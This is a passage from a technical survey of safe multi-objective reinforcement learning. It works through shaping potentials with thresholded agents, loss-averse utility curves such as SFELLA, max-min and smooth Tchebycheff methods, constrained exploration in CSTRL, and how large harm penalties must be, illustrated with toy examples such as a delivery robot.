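The potential of the current state cancels, and if the starting state has a potential of zero, no shift remains. In the example, without discounting, the agent collected a shaping reward of −3 on its way into the state. Adding this to +1 and −3 gives −2 and −6 again.

If a programmer leaves out the factor γᵗ in front of the Q-value, the two potentials no longer match. With γ at 0.9 and a potential of −3, the agent would still overrate the safety of every action by almost 2 points after ten steps.

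Some thresholded agents do not need the past rewards. Dornheim states that the basic method works if episodes are finite and the thresholded rewards are zero until the last step, because there are then no earlier rewards to add up. A shaping reward usually arrives at every step, so it breaks this condition even in problems that met it without shaping.

Alternatively, the designer can shift the threshold by the potential and compare the shaped Q-value with t − Φ(s). In the example this threshold is −1, so a shaped Q-value of +1 passes and one of −3 fails. Adding the potential back to the Q-value has the same effect. Either way, the agent chooses as it would without shaping, including any mistake it would make by ignoring earlier damage. If the designer instead uses a fixed potential to set the initial Q-values, as Wiewiora's result allows, the learned values approach the unshaped ones and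 the threshold can stay at t.

Low-impact agents may need the first repair even if nobody adds a shaping reward, because their safety reward is itself a change in potential. Suppose an agent in Doors has a safety threshold of 0 and looks only at future rewards. Once it has opened a door, leaving it open brings no further penalty, so that option has a safety value of 0 and meets the threshold. Closing the door is worth +1, but the threshold clips this to 0, so the options tie on safety and the agent leaves the door open because that is faster. At the start, the agent's learned values already reflect that it will leave the door open. Going through the doors is therefore worth −1, which is below the threshold, so the agent walks around the corridor and scores 41 instead of 43. If the agent also counts the past reward of −1, leaving the door open totals −1 and closing it totals 0, so it closes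 the door.

### When the starting state varies

If episodes start in different states, the leftover −Φ(s₀) varies between them. SER applies the utility to average returns, so only the average starting potential matters. Every policy's average return shifts by the same amount because the agent can't influence where it starts, and there is no shift if the average starting potential is zero.

Under ESR, which applies the utility to each episode, it isn't enough for the starting potentials to average zero. The owner tolerates up to 10 points of damage per trip and subtracts 100 from the task return if there is more. Suppose a route through the café always does 8 points of damage and has a task return of 10, which beats the corridor's 5. The robot starts at either of two depots with equal probability, and their safety potentials are +4 and −4. From the first depot, the café's shaped safety return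 is −12, so the robot wrongly rejects it. From the second, it is −4, and a route with 14 points of real damage would count as within the limit. The designer has to give every starting state a potential of zero, or add Φ(s₀) back at the beginning of each episode.

Setting the potential to zero at every start state is also the safer choice under SER. An agent that picks actions by their Q-values compares the values at its current depot, not the average over both depots. Such agents have trouble with averages even without shaping. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) examines Space Traders, a small problem with nine deterministic policies and a threshold on success. It shows that methods that solve the original problem may fail after small changes to the environment or the rewards.

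A designer can also avoid the problem by adding the shaping after the utility is applied instead of before. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to include the reward accumulated so far in the state and so obtain a single reward that ranks whole episodes exactly as the thresholded comparison does. The 1999 theorem applies to that single reward, so shaping it with any bounded potential doesn't change which policies are optimal, provided final potentials are zero. However, the larger state space makes learning harder.

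### Curves instead of thresholds

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) replaces the threshold with smooth curves that penalise losses more than they reward gains. The agent applies a curve f to its value on each objective and adds up the results. Because large losses dominate the sum, this is a softened form of maximising the worst objective.

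Their main proposal is split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA):

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

Exponential loss aversion (ELA) uses 1 − exp(−x) for every value of x. It differs only by a constant from an earlier utility called MORE, and the two produced identical behaviour in a test. Squared error based alignment (SEBA) leaves the task value unchanged and replaces a safety value x with −x², assuming that safety is never above zero.

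| Value x | SFELLA | ELA | SEBA, task | SEBA, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 10 | not defined |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1 | not defined |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.72 | −1.72 | −1 | −1 |
| −5 | −147.4 | −147.4 | −5 | −25 |

Curves like these can select policies that no weighted sum would. If we measure the delivery robot's damage in tens of points, so that a broken vase counts as 2 units of damage, and apply SFELLA to the average returns, the corridor scores highest at 1.14, compared with 1.10 for the outside path and 0.68 for the showroom. But the result depends on the units. The outside path scores highest if we measure damage in single points, and the showroom does if we measure it in hundreds.

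It depends on potentials as well. With damage still in tens, a starting potential of −1 on safety raises the showroom's score to 2.40, ahead of the corridor's 2.20. A starting potential of +0.5 puts the outside path first. For ELA, the effect of a shift has a simple form, since

1 − exp(−(x − Φ)) = 1 − exp(Φ) · exp(−x).

Shaping multiplies the exponential term for that objective by exp(Φ), which in effect changes the objective's weight. With a potential of −3 on safety, the safety term shrinks to about a twentieth of its unshaped value. If every objective had the same potential, all the terms would change by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same.

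When the utility is a curve, there is no single threshold to move, so the agent must either add the potential back before applying the curve or use the whole-episode sum with a starting potential of zero. The designer also cannot write the curve into an ordinary reward, because Skalse and Abate proved that scalar rewards that depend only on the latest step cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utilities, including exponential and quadratic ones.

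### SFELLA against the threshold

Smith and colleagues tested the curves in the four grid worlds with bottles, boxes and doors. In an earlier version, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), they explain that the agents apply the curves to Q-values when choosing actions, not to each reward as it arrives. After training, each agent ran for another 100 episodes without learning. They used the original rewards and eight rescaled versions, each of which multiplied either the task reward or the safety reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

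The table gives hidden scores with the original rewards. The training scores are averages over all 5,000 episodes, including those in which the agents still moved almost at random.

| World | SFELLA, training | Threshold, training | SFELLA, final | Threshold, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |
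| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |

SFELLA made fewer serious mistakes during training in three worlds, where both agents finished with nearly the same score. In Sokoban it usually failed. Its final average of 4.36 is consistent with 19 of the 100 runs ending with the safe route, worth 40, and 81 with the box in the corner, worth −4. Multiplying the safety reward by 10 raised SFELLA's score to 40 as well.

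Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA to cope better than the threshold when the safety rewards changed scale, because a threshold suits only the scale it was chosen for, but the evidence was mixed. They report that SFELLA did better during training in 5 of the 16 cases with rescaled safety rewards and worse in 2, though their results table marks 6 as significantly better. With rescaled task rewards, the same table shows that SFELLA did better in 10 cases and worse in 5.

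In Doors, the scale of the safety rewards changes which plan SFELLA prefers. At the original scale, leaving the doors open scores ln 46 − 1.72 = 2.11, and closing them scores ln 44 = 3.78. With safety rewards a tenth as large, the score for leaving them open rises to 3.72, still slightly worse than closing them. With safety rewards a hundredth as large, it rises to 3.82 and leaving them open becomes the better plan. The trained agents closed the doors at the first two scales and left them open at the third, consistent with these scores. The thresholded agent already left them open when safety rewards were a tenth as large, presumably because the smaller penalty no longer fell below its threshold.

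### Why the thresholded agent stalls

SFELLA's largest advantage was in BreakableBottles, where some thresholded agents stalled while holding two bottles. With clipped values, the task value can only break ties as long as every action's safety value is below the threshold, so the value of the delivery couldn't get these agents moving again. Random moves early in training make stalling more likely, because they raise the estimated risk of every plan that would complete the task.

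SFELLA always counts the task objective. Suppose the agent holds two bottles, is four steps from the delivery point, and expects to lose 0.3 bottles on the way. Moving on has a task value of 46, so it scores ln 47 − 0.35, or about 3.5, where 0.35 is the penalty for the expected bottle loss. If the agent expects to lose 10 points by waiting, then waiting scores about −22,000, because SFELLA applies the exponential to losses on the task objective too.

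Smith and colleagues concede that stalling is probably the right behaviour when a minimum level of safety is essential and the task is optional. They also expect stalling to become more likely as the number of objectives grows, because almost any action will look bad on at least one of them. They propose that the agent should ask a human for help when its non-linear rule blocks an action it would have taken under a plain sum and it has no other usable plan.

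### A curve that penalises repairs

With the original rewards, SEBA did no better than a plain sum. Smith and colleagues traced the failure to the safety reward, which is a potential difference. Squaring removes its sign, so SEBA counts the +1 for closing a door as −1, the same as for opening it. An agent beside an open door that considers only future rewards would have a reason to leave it open. SEBA needs a safety value that measures how much damage exists, such as the negative of the number of open doors, instead of how much the damage has changed.

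The sign is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SEBA's curve was also too flat at the original reward scale. Leaving the doors open has a total safety return of −1, and squaring 1 leaves it unchanged. SEBA therefore scores that plan 44 and the plan with closed doors 43, as the plain sum does, even if the agent accounts for past rewards correctly. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety rewards by 10, SEBA matched the thresholded agent's final scores in Doors, Sokoban and BreakableBottles, although the reward was still a potential difference.

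### Coarser feedback

To test whether smoothness helped SFELLA, Smith and colleagues rounded one objective at a time before applying the curve. In BreakableBottles, SFELLA's average training score was 6.61 when they rounded safety to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 when they rounded it to the nearest whole number, and 1.39 when they rounded it to the nearest 100. Rounding the task value to the nearest 100 instead reduced the score to −40.38.

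The coarsest settings are weak evidence about smoothness. An agent that rounds safety to the nearest 100 counts one broken bottle as zero, so it ignores safety and performs like the plain sum. The result for whole numbers is more informative, because SFELLA still did better than the thresholded agent's 1.82 although a 27 per cent risk of dropping a bottle also rounds to zero. In UnbreakableBottles, rounding safety to whole numbers improved the score slightly, from 27.94 to 28.77, probably because a dropped bottle does little harm in that world.

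Small worlds are good for exposing faults of this kind, because we can list the plans, calculate which one each rule should prefer and compare that with what the agent did. They are a poor guide to which rule would work best elsewhere. One argument for SFELLA is that nobody could set sensible thresholds for dozens of objectives, but these worlds have only two, so they don't test it. SFELLA's success in Sokoban also depended on a suitable scale for the safety reward. The experimenters could recognise a suitable scale because they had the hidden score, whereas the designer of a real robot would have to choose one without it.

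### Food, drink and gold

The last experiment had at most three objectives and no final state. In a world that Rolf first used, an agent moves between a square with food and a square with drink, and collecting one uses up the other. With a plain sum, the agent settled on one resource. With SFELLA or MORE, it moved back and forth, and the two methods did about equally well over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps.

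Smith and colleagues then added a square with gold, which doesn't run out while the agent is elsewhere, and raised the gold's value from 0.1 to 1.6 per step. At the highest value, SFELLA collected about 413 more units of gold than MORE over the last 5,000 steps, with a small loss of food and drink. MORE visited the gold most often when it was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often when it was worth more. MORE's curve levels off above zero, so an agent that already has plenty of gold gains almost nothing from further visits, while the penalty for missing food and drink grows exponentially.

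SFELLA's logarithm has no upper limit, so it stays responsive to large gains, but a large enough gain can outweigh harm. To offset a safety loss of 1, the agent has to increase its task return by a factor of roughly 5.6. For a loss of 5, the factor is about 10⁶⁴, which no task will ever offer. But if the designer measures the same damage in units five times as large, the loss of 5 becomes a loss of 1, and the factor falls to roughly 5.6.

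## Protecting the worst-served objective with smoothing and entropy

SFELLA's curve gives extra influence to an objective that is doing badly, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the harm. Max-min reinforcement learning rules that out. The agent maximises

min(J₁, J₂, …, J_K),

where J_k is its expected return on objective k, so raising any objective except the lowest adds nothing to its score. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a learning algorithm for this aim that relies on an entropy term, a reward for randomness. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, smoothed a related score and combined it with a safety guarantee that covers the learning period.

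### Why the best policy may be random

Park and colleagues use an example with one state and three actions. At every step, the first action pays (3, 0), the second (0, 3) and the third (1, 1). With γ at 0.99, the returns are:

| Policy | Expected return | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | (300, 0) | 0 |
| Always the third action | (100, 100) | 100 |
| First or second, by coin toss at each step | (150, 150) | 150 |

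No fixed choice of action reaches 150. An agent with a memory could alternate between the first two actions and get returns of about 150.8 and 149.2, so randomness partly makes up for a lack of memory. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that random policies and policies that take past rewards into account both make outcomes fairer across objectives.

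Like SER, the score uses average returns. If the agent tossed its coin once per episode and repeated the chosen action throughout, its expected return would still be (150, 150), even though each episode would give one of the objectives nothing.

Max-min also compares the raw numbers, so the objectives need a common unit and a common zero. The delivery robot's safety return is never above 0 and its task return is never below 2, so safety is always the lower one and the robot goes outside however large the task return is. If the designer instead awards 10 safety points per trip and deducts damage from those, the task and safety returns are (10, 0) for the showroom, (5, 5) for the corridor and (2, 10) for the outside path. The best policy then uses the showroom on four trips in nine and the outside path on the rest, which gives about 5.56 on both objectives. The 10 points would not change which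 policy maximises a weighted sum. A safety potential of −10 at the starting point would have the same effect on a max-min agent as the 10 points.

Ordinary Q-learning can't directly maximise the minimum or other non-linear utilities. If we gave the agent the lower of its two rewards at each step, it would get 0 for either of the first two actions and 1 for the third. It would therefore keep choosing the third action and get 100 instead of 150.

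### A search over weights

The lowest return is also the smallest weighted average of the returns, since the smallest average puts all the weight on the lowest. We can therefore treat max-min as a game in which the agent picks a policy to raise the weighted average and an opponent picks the weights to lower it. Park and colleagues write the problem as a linear program over how often the agent takes each action in each state. By linear-programming duality, the value is the same whichever player moves first:

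max over policies of min over weights = min over weights of max over policies.

For fixed weights, the inner problem on the right is ordinary reinforcement learning. The task is then to find the weights that minimise the best weighted return, L(w). L is convex, so descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

In the example, if the first objective has weight w, L(w) is 100 times the largest of 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. It is 210 at w = 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 150 at w = 0.5. That minimum is the correct max-min value, but the weights don't identify the correct policy. At w = 0.5 the first two actions tie, and an agent that always takes the first gets a return of 0 on the second objective. The same problem arose with the delivery robot at a weight of 5/9, where every mixture of showroom and outside path scored equally well.

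The entropy term resolves the tie. Park and colleagues add a bonus of τH to the reward on every objective, where H is the entropy of the agent's choice in the current state and τ (the α of the first section) sets the bonus's strength. The best policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), so tied actions are equally likely. With τ = 0.1, the agent in the example takes each of the first two actions 49.8 per cent of the time and the third 0.3 per cent. If the right mixture is uneven, the weights settle slightly to one side of the tie. The entropy term also smooths the corners of L, so a program can follow its slope.

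The algorithm starts with equal weights and trains a neural network to estimate Q-values. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts according to its current network and stores the results.
2. The program draws 20 sets of weights close to the current ones and makes 20 copies of the network.
3. It gives each copy one training update with its own weights, using the same stored data, and reads off the copy's value for the starting state. This is an estimate of L at those weights.
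4. It fits a linear function to the 20 estimates and discards the copies.
5. It moves the weights a small step down the fitted slope, then adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
6. It trains the main network with the new weights.

With exact values, the slope of L with respect to an objective's weight is the agent's return on that objective plus an entropy bonus that is the same for every objective. Gradient descent on L therefore shifts weight from well-served objectives to badly served ones. Park and colleagues prove that the fitted slope approaches the slope of a slightly smoothed L as the number of copies grows. Their proof assumes correct values of L, but one training update gives only a rough estimate.

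### Mazes, traffic lights and sea otters

Park and colleagues compared their agent with one that maximised the average of the objectives and one that chose the action whose lowest Q-value across the objectives was highest. The second approach is closer to maximising the expected minimum of the returns than the minimum of the expected returns.

| Test | Max-min | Average | Highest minimum Q-value |
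|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room: items of type 1 and type 2 collected | 0.96, 2.88 | 0.76, 2.56 | 0.64, 0.60 |
| Traffic lights: return for the worst-served road | −1455 | −2397 | −1837 |
| Species conservation: returns for otters and their prey | 27, 38 | 4, 87 | 22, 29 |

Four-Room is a maze with one item of type 1 near one exit and three of type 2 near another. A single policy is best for both types, so this test measures how well the agents learn but provides little information about fairness. The third agent did badly because its Q-values could start at zero, and the lower of two values stays at zero until the agent has collected both types.

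In the traffic test, the objectives do conflict. Four roads meet at a junction, and four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west. Every 30 seconds the agent picks one of four light phases, and each road's reward falls as its cars wait longer. The max-min agent's return for the worst-served road was 39 per cent closer to zero than the average-maximising agent's, and the standard deviation between roads fell from 937 to 175. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues fixed the weights at 0.25 and changed nothing else, the gap between the roads widened again, so the improvement came mainly from the search over weights.

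In the conservation test, the max-min agent balanced the objectives more equally but had a lower total return, 65 compared with 91 for the agent that maximised the average. The agent that maximised the average had a return of only 4 for the endangered otters.

### What the entropy term costs

Unlike potential-based shaping, an entropy bonus changes the optimal policy. In the one-state example, the exact solution never uses the third action. With τ = 1, the agent takes that action 23 per cent of the time, and its lowest return falls from 150 to about 138.

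Park and colleagues calculate the gap only for that example, but a general bound follows from the definitions. With n actions, the entropy at each step lies between 0 and log n. The discounted bonus over an endless episode therefore lies between 0 and

B = τ log n / (1 − γ).

Let M(π) be the lowest expected return of policy π, and M_τ(π) the same with the bonus included. Every objective receives the same bonus, so M_τ exceeds M by between 0 and B. If π\* maximises M and π_τ maximises M_τ, then

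M(π_τ) + B ≥ M_τ(π_τ) ≥ M_τ(π\*) ≥ M(π\*).

The middle step holds because π_τ maximises the score with the bonus. The lowest return therefore falls by at most B. For τ = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99, B is 0.01 × ln 4 / (1 − 0.99), or about 1.39.

The traffic agent learned with τ fixed at 0.1, which gives a bound of 13.9, or about 1 per cent of its return for the worst-served road. Park and colleagues expect the gap to shrink because they reduce the randomness during training. However, their settings reduce only the randomness of exploration, and only to 0.1.

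A loss of 1.39 is small if the agent can earn up to 1 point per step, for a total of 100. If the lowest objective counts broken vases, the same bound allows more than one extra broken vase. The bound also does not cover the other objectives, which can lose more.

For a safety objective, the main concern is that the policy gives every action some probability, including dangerous ones. Suppose three safe actions have equal Q-values and a dangerous action's is 0.05 lower. With τ = 0.01, the agent takes the dangerous action on about 0.22 per cent of steps. Over 300 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 49 per cent. If the gap is 0.2 instead, that chance falls to about one in five million.

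That difference depends on the weight on safety. If safety has a weight of 0.05, a mistake that loses 1 safety point lowers the Q-value by only 0.05. At the solution, only objectives that share the lowest return can have any weight, so the agent has no incentive to protect safety if its return is even slightly above the lowest.

If the trained agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the tie returns and one objective may get nothing, so this isn't a general remedy. A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can remove them before the agent chooses at random. The traffic simulator has a safeguard of this kind, inserting a yellow light whenever the phase changes. A random choice there can make drivers wait longer, but we can't tell from this test what would happen where a wrong action causes a crash. Park and colleagues also describe a version that penalises distance from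 a reference policy. Entropy regularisation is the special case where the reference policy picks all actions equally often.

Later work has kept the max-min aim but changed the method. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat the problem as a regularised two-player game and prove that the latest policy converges, so the agent need not average over earlier ones. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, give algorithms for maximising the reward of the worst-off group even when there are exponentially many overlapping groups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, use a regulariser to optimise fairness goals from a fixed dataset. None of these methods sets a limit on harm. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained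 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, combine max-min with explicit constraints, but Li and colleagues point out that existing constrained methods may still break their limits while the agent is learning.

### Measuring each objective against its own best

Li and colleagues use the Tchebycheff scalarisation, which is the Chebyshev rule of the first section under another spelling. Let V_i be a policy's expected return on objective i, V_i\* the highest return that any permitted policy can reach on that objective alone, and λ_i the designer's weight. The weighted shortfall is

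x_i = λ_i(V_i\* − V_i),

and the rule picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Changing the zero point of an objective no longer matters, because V_i and V_i\* change by the same amount. A potential at the starting state cancels for the same reason. The units still matter, and the designer has to allow for them in the weights.

The largest shortfall has a corner wherever the worst objective changes, which is awkward for methods that follow a slope. The rule also ignores improvements in every other objective. It scores shortfalls of (2, 1) and (2, 0) equally, so it may return a policy that another one dominates. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with

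S = μ log[exp(x₁/μ) + … + exp(x_m/μ)],

where m is the number of objectives and μ sets the amount of smoothing. Every objective with a positive weight now has some influence. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, this version can find every Pareto-optimal policy while excluding the dominated ones. According to *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), the rule approaches the original maximum as μ goes to zero and a weighted sum as μ becomes very large.

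The smoothing error is easy to bound. The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most m times that term. Taking logarithms gives

max x_i ≤ S ≤ max x_i + μ log m.

The policy that minimises S therefore has a largest shortfall at most μ log m above the smallest possible. For example, policy A has shortfalls of (2, 1) and policy B has shortfalls of (1.9, 1.9). The original rule selects B because its largest shortfall is smaller. With μ = 1, S is 2.31 for A and 2.59 for B, so the smooth rule selects A, whose largest shortfall is 0.1 higher than B's. This is within the bound of 0.69. With μ = 0.1, S is 2.00 for A and 1.97 for B, so both rules select B.

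This bound resembles the one for entropy, but it has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the smoothing applies once to the expected returns, not at every step. S is the maximum, over all weights w that add up to 1, of the weighted average of the shortfalls plus μ times the entropy of w. The smoothing therefore adds entropy to the weights on the objectives, not to the agent's actions. The best policy may still be random to balance the objectives, but it receives no bonus for trying a dangerous action.

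Li and colleagues add a small constant to each V_i\* and consider only policies that meet the safety limits. They prove that, if the agent may use random policies, minimising S for every set of positive weights finds exactly the safe Pareto-optimal policies. For any one set of weights, all solutions have the same returns, which removes the tie between mixtures that occurred with the weighted sum.

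### Exploring within a budget

Constrained smooth Tchebycheff reinforcement learning (CSTRL) treats safety as a separate cost with a budget, which can apply to a whole episode or a single step. The agent must try unfamiliar actions to learn their effects, including whether they incur this cost.

CSTRL estimates every reward, cost and transition probability, each with a margin of error that shrinks as the agent gathers data. It adds the margin to the reward estimates, which makes rarely tried actions look attractive. It then uses these optimistic rewards to compute a candidate policy that would stay within the budget if the costs were at the low end of their margins.

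Before an episode starts, the algorithm takes the pessimistic view and calculates U, the highest average cost the candidate could have given the data so far. If U is above the budget b, a lottery decides whether the agent follows the candidate or a policy already known to be safe, with average cost c. The safe policy's probability is

(U − b) / (U − c),

which brings the average cost to exactly b in the worst case. Suppose the delivery robot has a damage budget of 5 and knows that the outside path does no damage. The candidate is the showroom route, and for all the robot knows, it breaks a 20-point vase on every trip. The robot then goes outside with probability 15/20 and through the showroom on one trip in four. Since the showroom really costs 10 on average, the expected damage is 2.5. With more data, both margins close in on the true cost, and the candidate itself becomes a mixture that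 meets the budget. The margins thus affect how the agent learns, but their effect on the final policy fades.

CSTRL also has to estimate each V_i\*, so it runs one extra policy per objective and puts all of them through the same safety check. After each round it moves weight towards the objectives with the largest shortfalls. At the end, it averages how often the policies took each action in each state and returns a single policy with those frequencies. A second version explores safely before anyone has stated a preference, then uses the stored data to compute a policy for any weights, so an owner whose priorities change wouldn't have to send the robot out to explore again.

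### What zero violation means

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy that CSTRL runs has zero violation. They define violation as the amount by which a policy's expected cost, averaged over the lottery, exceeds the budget. The robot in the example therefore has zero violation, even though on one trip in four it follows a route whose average damage is twice the budget, and half of those trips break a vase. The version with a budget for each step also limits expected cost, so it doesn't rule out individual accidents either.

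The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and cost signals that are correct on average. It also assumes that the agent starts with a policy whose cost is strictly below every limit, and that it knows this cost. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest using a conservative rule-based controller as this policy. If the agent knows the safe policy but not its cost, it can run the policy until it has a good estimate, and the guarantee still holds. If it must find a safe policy by itself, it may exceed the limits during an initial phase, but the total violation has a bound that doesn't grow with further training.

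That limit can still be high. Take a world with 25 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, in which each step costs at most 1, the budget is 5 and the safest policy has zero cost. If we ignore constants and logarithms in the formulas, the initial phase could last about a million episodes. Even if the agent knows the safe policy from the start, the bound on the gap between its final score and the best possible score doesn't fall below 1 until about a trillion episodes. Worst-case bounds are often much more pessimistic than actual performance, but Li and colleagues report no experiments showing how CSTRL performs in practice.

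## How large a safety penalty must be: weights, rankings and budgets

CSTRL keeps average damage within a budget that the designer sets in advance. A more common method is to subtract a penalty for harm from the task reward. Unlike a potential, this penalty is meant to change which policy is best, and it does so only if it is large enough.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between three policies. The fast one earns 10 points and does 1 unit of harm, the careful one earns 9 and does 0.25, and the harmless one earns 7 and does none. The table shows their scores for three weights on harm.

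| Weight on harm | Fast | Careful | Harmless | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.75 | 7 | Fast |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Careful |
| 9 | 1 | 6.75 | 7 | Harmless |

The harmless policy scores higher than the fast one once the weight exceeds 3, so a designer who compares only these two might choose a weight of 4. At that weight, the robot follows the careful policy, which still does harm. The harmless policy scores highest overall only when the weight exceeds 8.

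For each harmful policy, the weight must exceed the extra task reward divided by the extra harm. This ratio is 3/1 = 3 for the fast policy and 2/0.25 = 8 for the careful one. Policies that do very little harm can therefore require the largest weights. If a fourth policy earned 7.5 and did 0.01 units of harm, the weight would have to exceed 0.5/0.01 = 50.

Sometimes no weight is large enough to eliminate harm. Suppose the robot can add any speed x to the harmless policy, which raises its reward by x and its harm by x². The ratio of added reward to added harm is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. With a weight of w, the best speed is 1/(2w), so a larger weight reduces the harm but never removes it.

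### A weight that makes ethical behaviour optimal

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient weight. Their agent has an individual objective, such as reaching a destination quickly, and an ethical one. The ethical reward is the sum of a penalty R_N for breaking norms and a bonus R_E for praiseworthy actions. A policy counts as ethical if it achieves the best possible return on both parts. The agent should learn whichever ethical policy has the highest individual return, and its reward is

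R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

where R₀ is the individual reward and w the ethical weight.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and each unethical one has a ratio like those above, so any weight greater than the largest ratio is sufficient. The proof does not cover the robot with a continuous range of speeds.

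The algorithm adds the penalty and the bonus together, so it also relies on the existence of an ethical policy. If one policy achieves the best result on both, only policies that do the same can maximise the sum. But if the robot could earn a bonus of 20 for rescuing a customer only by knocking someone else over, at a penalty of 10, no policy would be ethical in the required sense. With a large weight, the robot would then learn to accept the penalty to earn the bonus.

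The algorithm has three steps:

1. It computes the convex hull, which is the set of return vectors that are best for some weight.
2. It picks out the vector with the highest ethical return and the one with the next highest.
3. It finds the weight at which these two score equally, and builds a single-reward environment with a slightly larger weight.

On the hull, the vector with the next highest ethical return always has the largest ratio, so the algorithm can ignore the others. This shortcut would fail if the algorithm considered policies off the hull too. Suppose a clumsy policy earns 7.5 and does 0.2 units of harm, which is less than the careful policy does. Its ratio is only 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. But mixing the careful and harmless policies gives a better result than the clumsy policy, so it isn't on the hull, and the algorithm correctly arrives at 8.

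Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on the Public Civility Game. Two agents start side by side on a small grid, and a piece of garbage blocks the one on the left, which is the learner. The other agent follows a fixed route but has a 50 per cent chance of staying put on the first step. The learner earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 on every other step. On the ethical objective, it earns 10 for pushing the garbage into a wastebasket and loses 10 for pushing it onto the other agent. With γ at 0.7, the hull contains three policies:

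| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | Below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

We can reconstruct the journeys from these returns. The unethical agent arrives in four steps and hits its neighbour half of the time. The ethical agent takes six steps and always uses a wastebasket. The regimented agent never hits its neighbour, but it uses a wastebasket only half of the time and saves a step when it doesn't. A weight of about 0.55 would be enough for the ethical policy to beat the unethical one, but it needs 0.7 to beat the regimented one as well.

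With a weight of 0.71, a Q-learning agent settled on the returns of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. At that weight, the ethical policy scores only about 0.012 more than the regimented one. A table of Q-values in a tiny world can resolve such a difference, but a neural network with noisy estimates might not. A designer who expects estimation errors should therefore choose a weight well above the minimum.

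The minimum weight also depends on the discount factor. The ethical agent reaches the wastebasket on its fifth step, so discounting reduces the bonus from 10 to 2.4. Without discounting, a weight of about 0.13 would be enough for the same three plans.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the game as far from realistic, and they tried no other environment. Their algorithm also needs the transition probabilities. A designer who has these and has computed the hull already knows the ethical policy, so training an agent to find it again may seem unnecessary, but the method also produces an environment in which that policy is optimal for any ordinary learning algorithm.

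### One penalty for many tasks

If the agent gets a new destination, the designer has to recompute the hull. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that works for every task in the same environment, provided the task rewards stay between known limits R_min and R_max. In the tasks they consider, there is no discounting, the agent must reach a goal, and entering an unsafe state ends the episode. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

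Their Minmax penalty is the reward

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}.

The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps to finish among policies that do finish. The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. If the reward in every unsafe state is below the Minmax penalty, the optimal policy is provably safe.

The formula is a worst-case version of the ratio of reward to harm. Two policies can differ in task reward by at most about D(R_max − R_min), and if they differ in risk at all, they differ by at least C. For the delivery robot's original three policies, the largest difference in reward is 3 and the smallest difference in harm is 0.25. Dividing 3 by 0.25 gives a weight of 12, which is sufficient but higher than the 8 the designer needs.

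In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1. One action leads straight to an unsafe state, and the other leads to the goal in two steps. D is 2 and C is 1, so the Minmax penalty is −2. This is the exact threshold, because the agent will choose the longer route only if the penalty for the unsafe state is larger than 2 in magnitude. If chance limited the agent's influence on the risk to 10 percentage points, C would be 0.1 and the same D would require a penalty ten times as large.

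The minimum in the definition of C must exclude pairs of routes that are equally safe, because such a pair would make the smallest difference zero and leave the penalty undefined.

The Minmax penalty is sufficient for safety, but it isn't always the smallest penalty that works. Suppose a one-step task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for reaching the unsafe state. The formula sets the unsafe reward to −1, yet the agent prefers the goal even if the designer leaves the unsafe reward at 0. This is a counterexample to Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that any reward above the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe.

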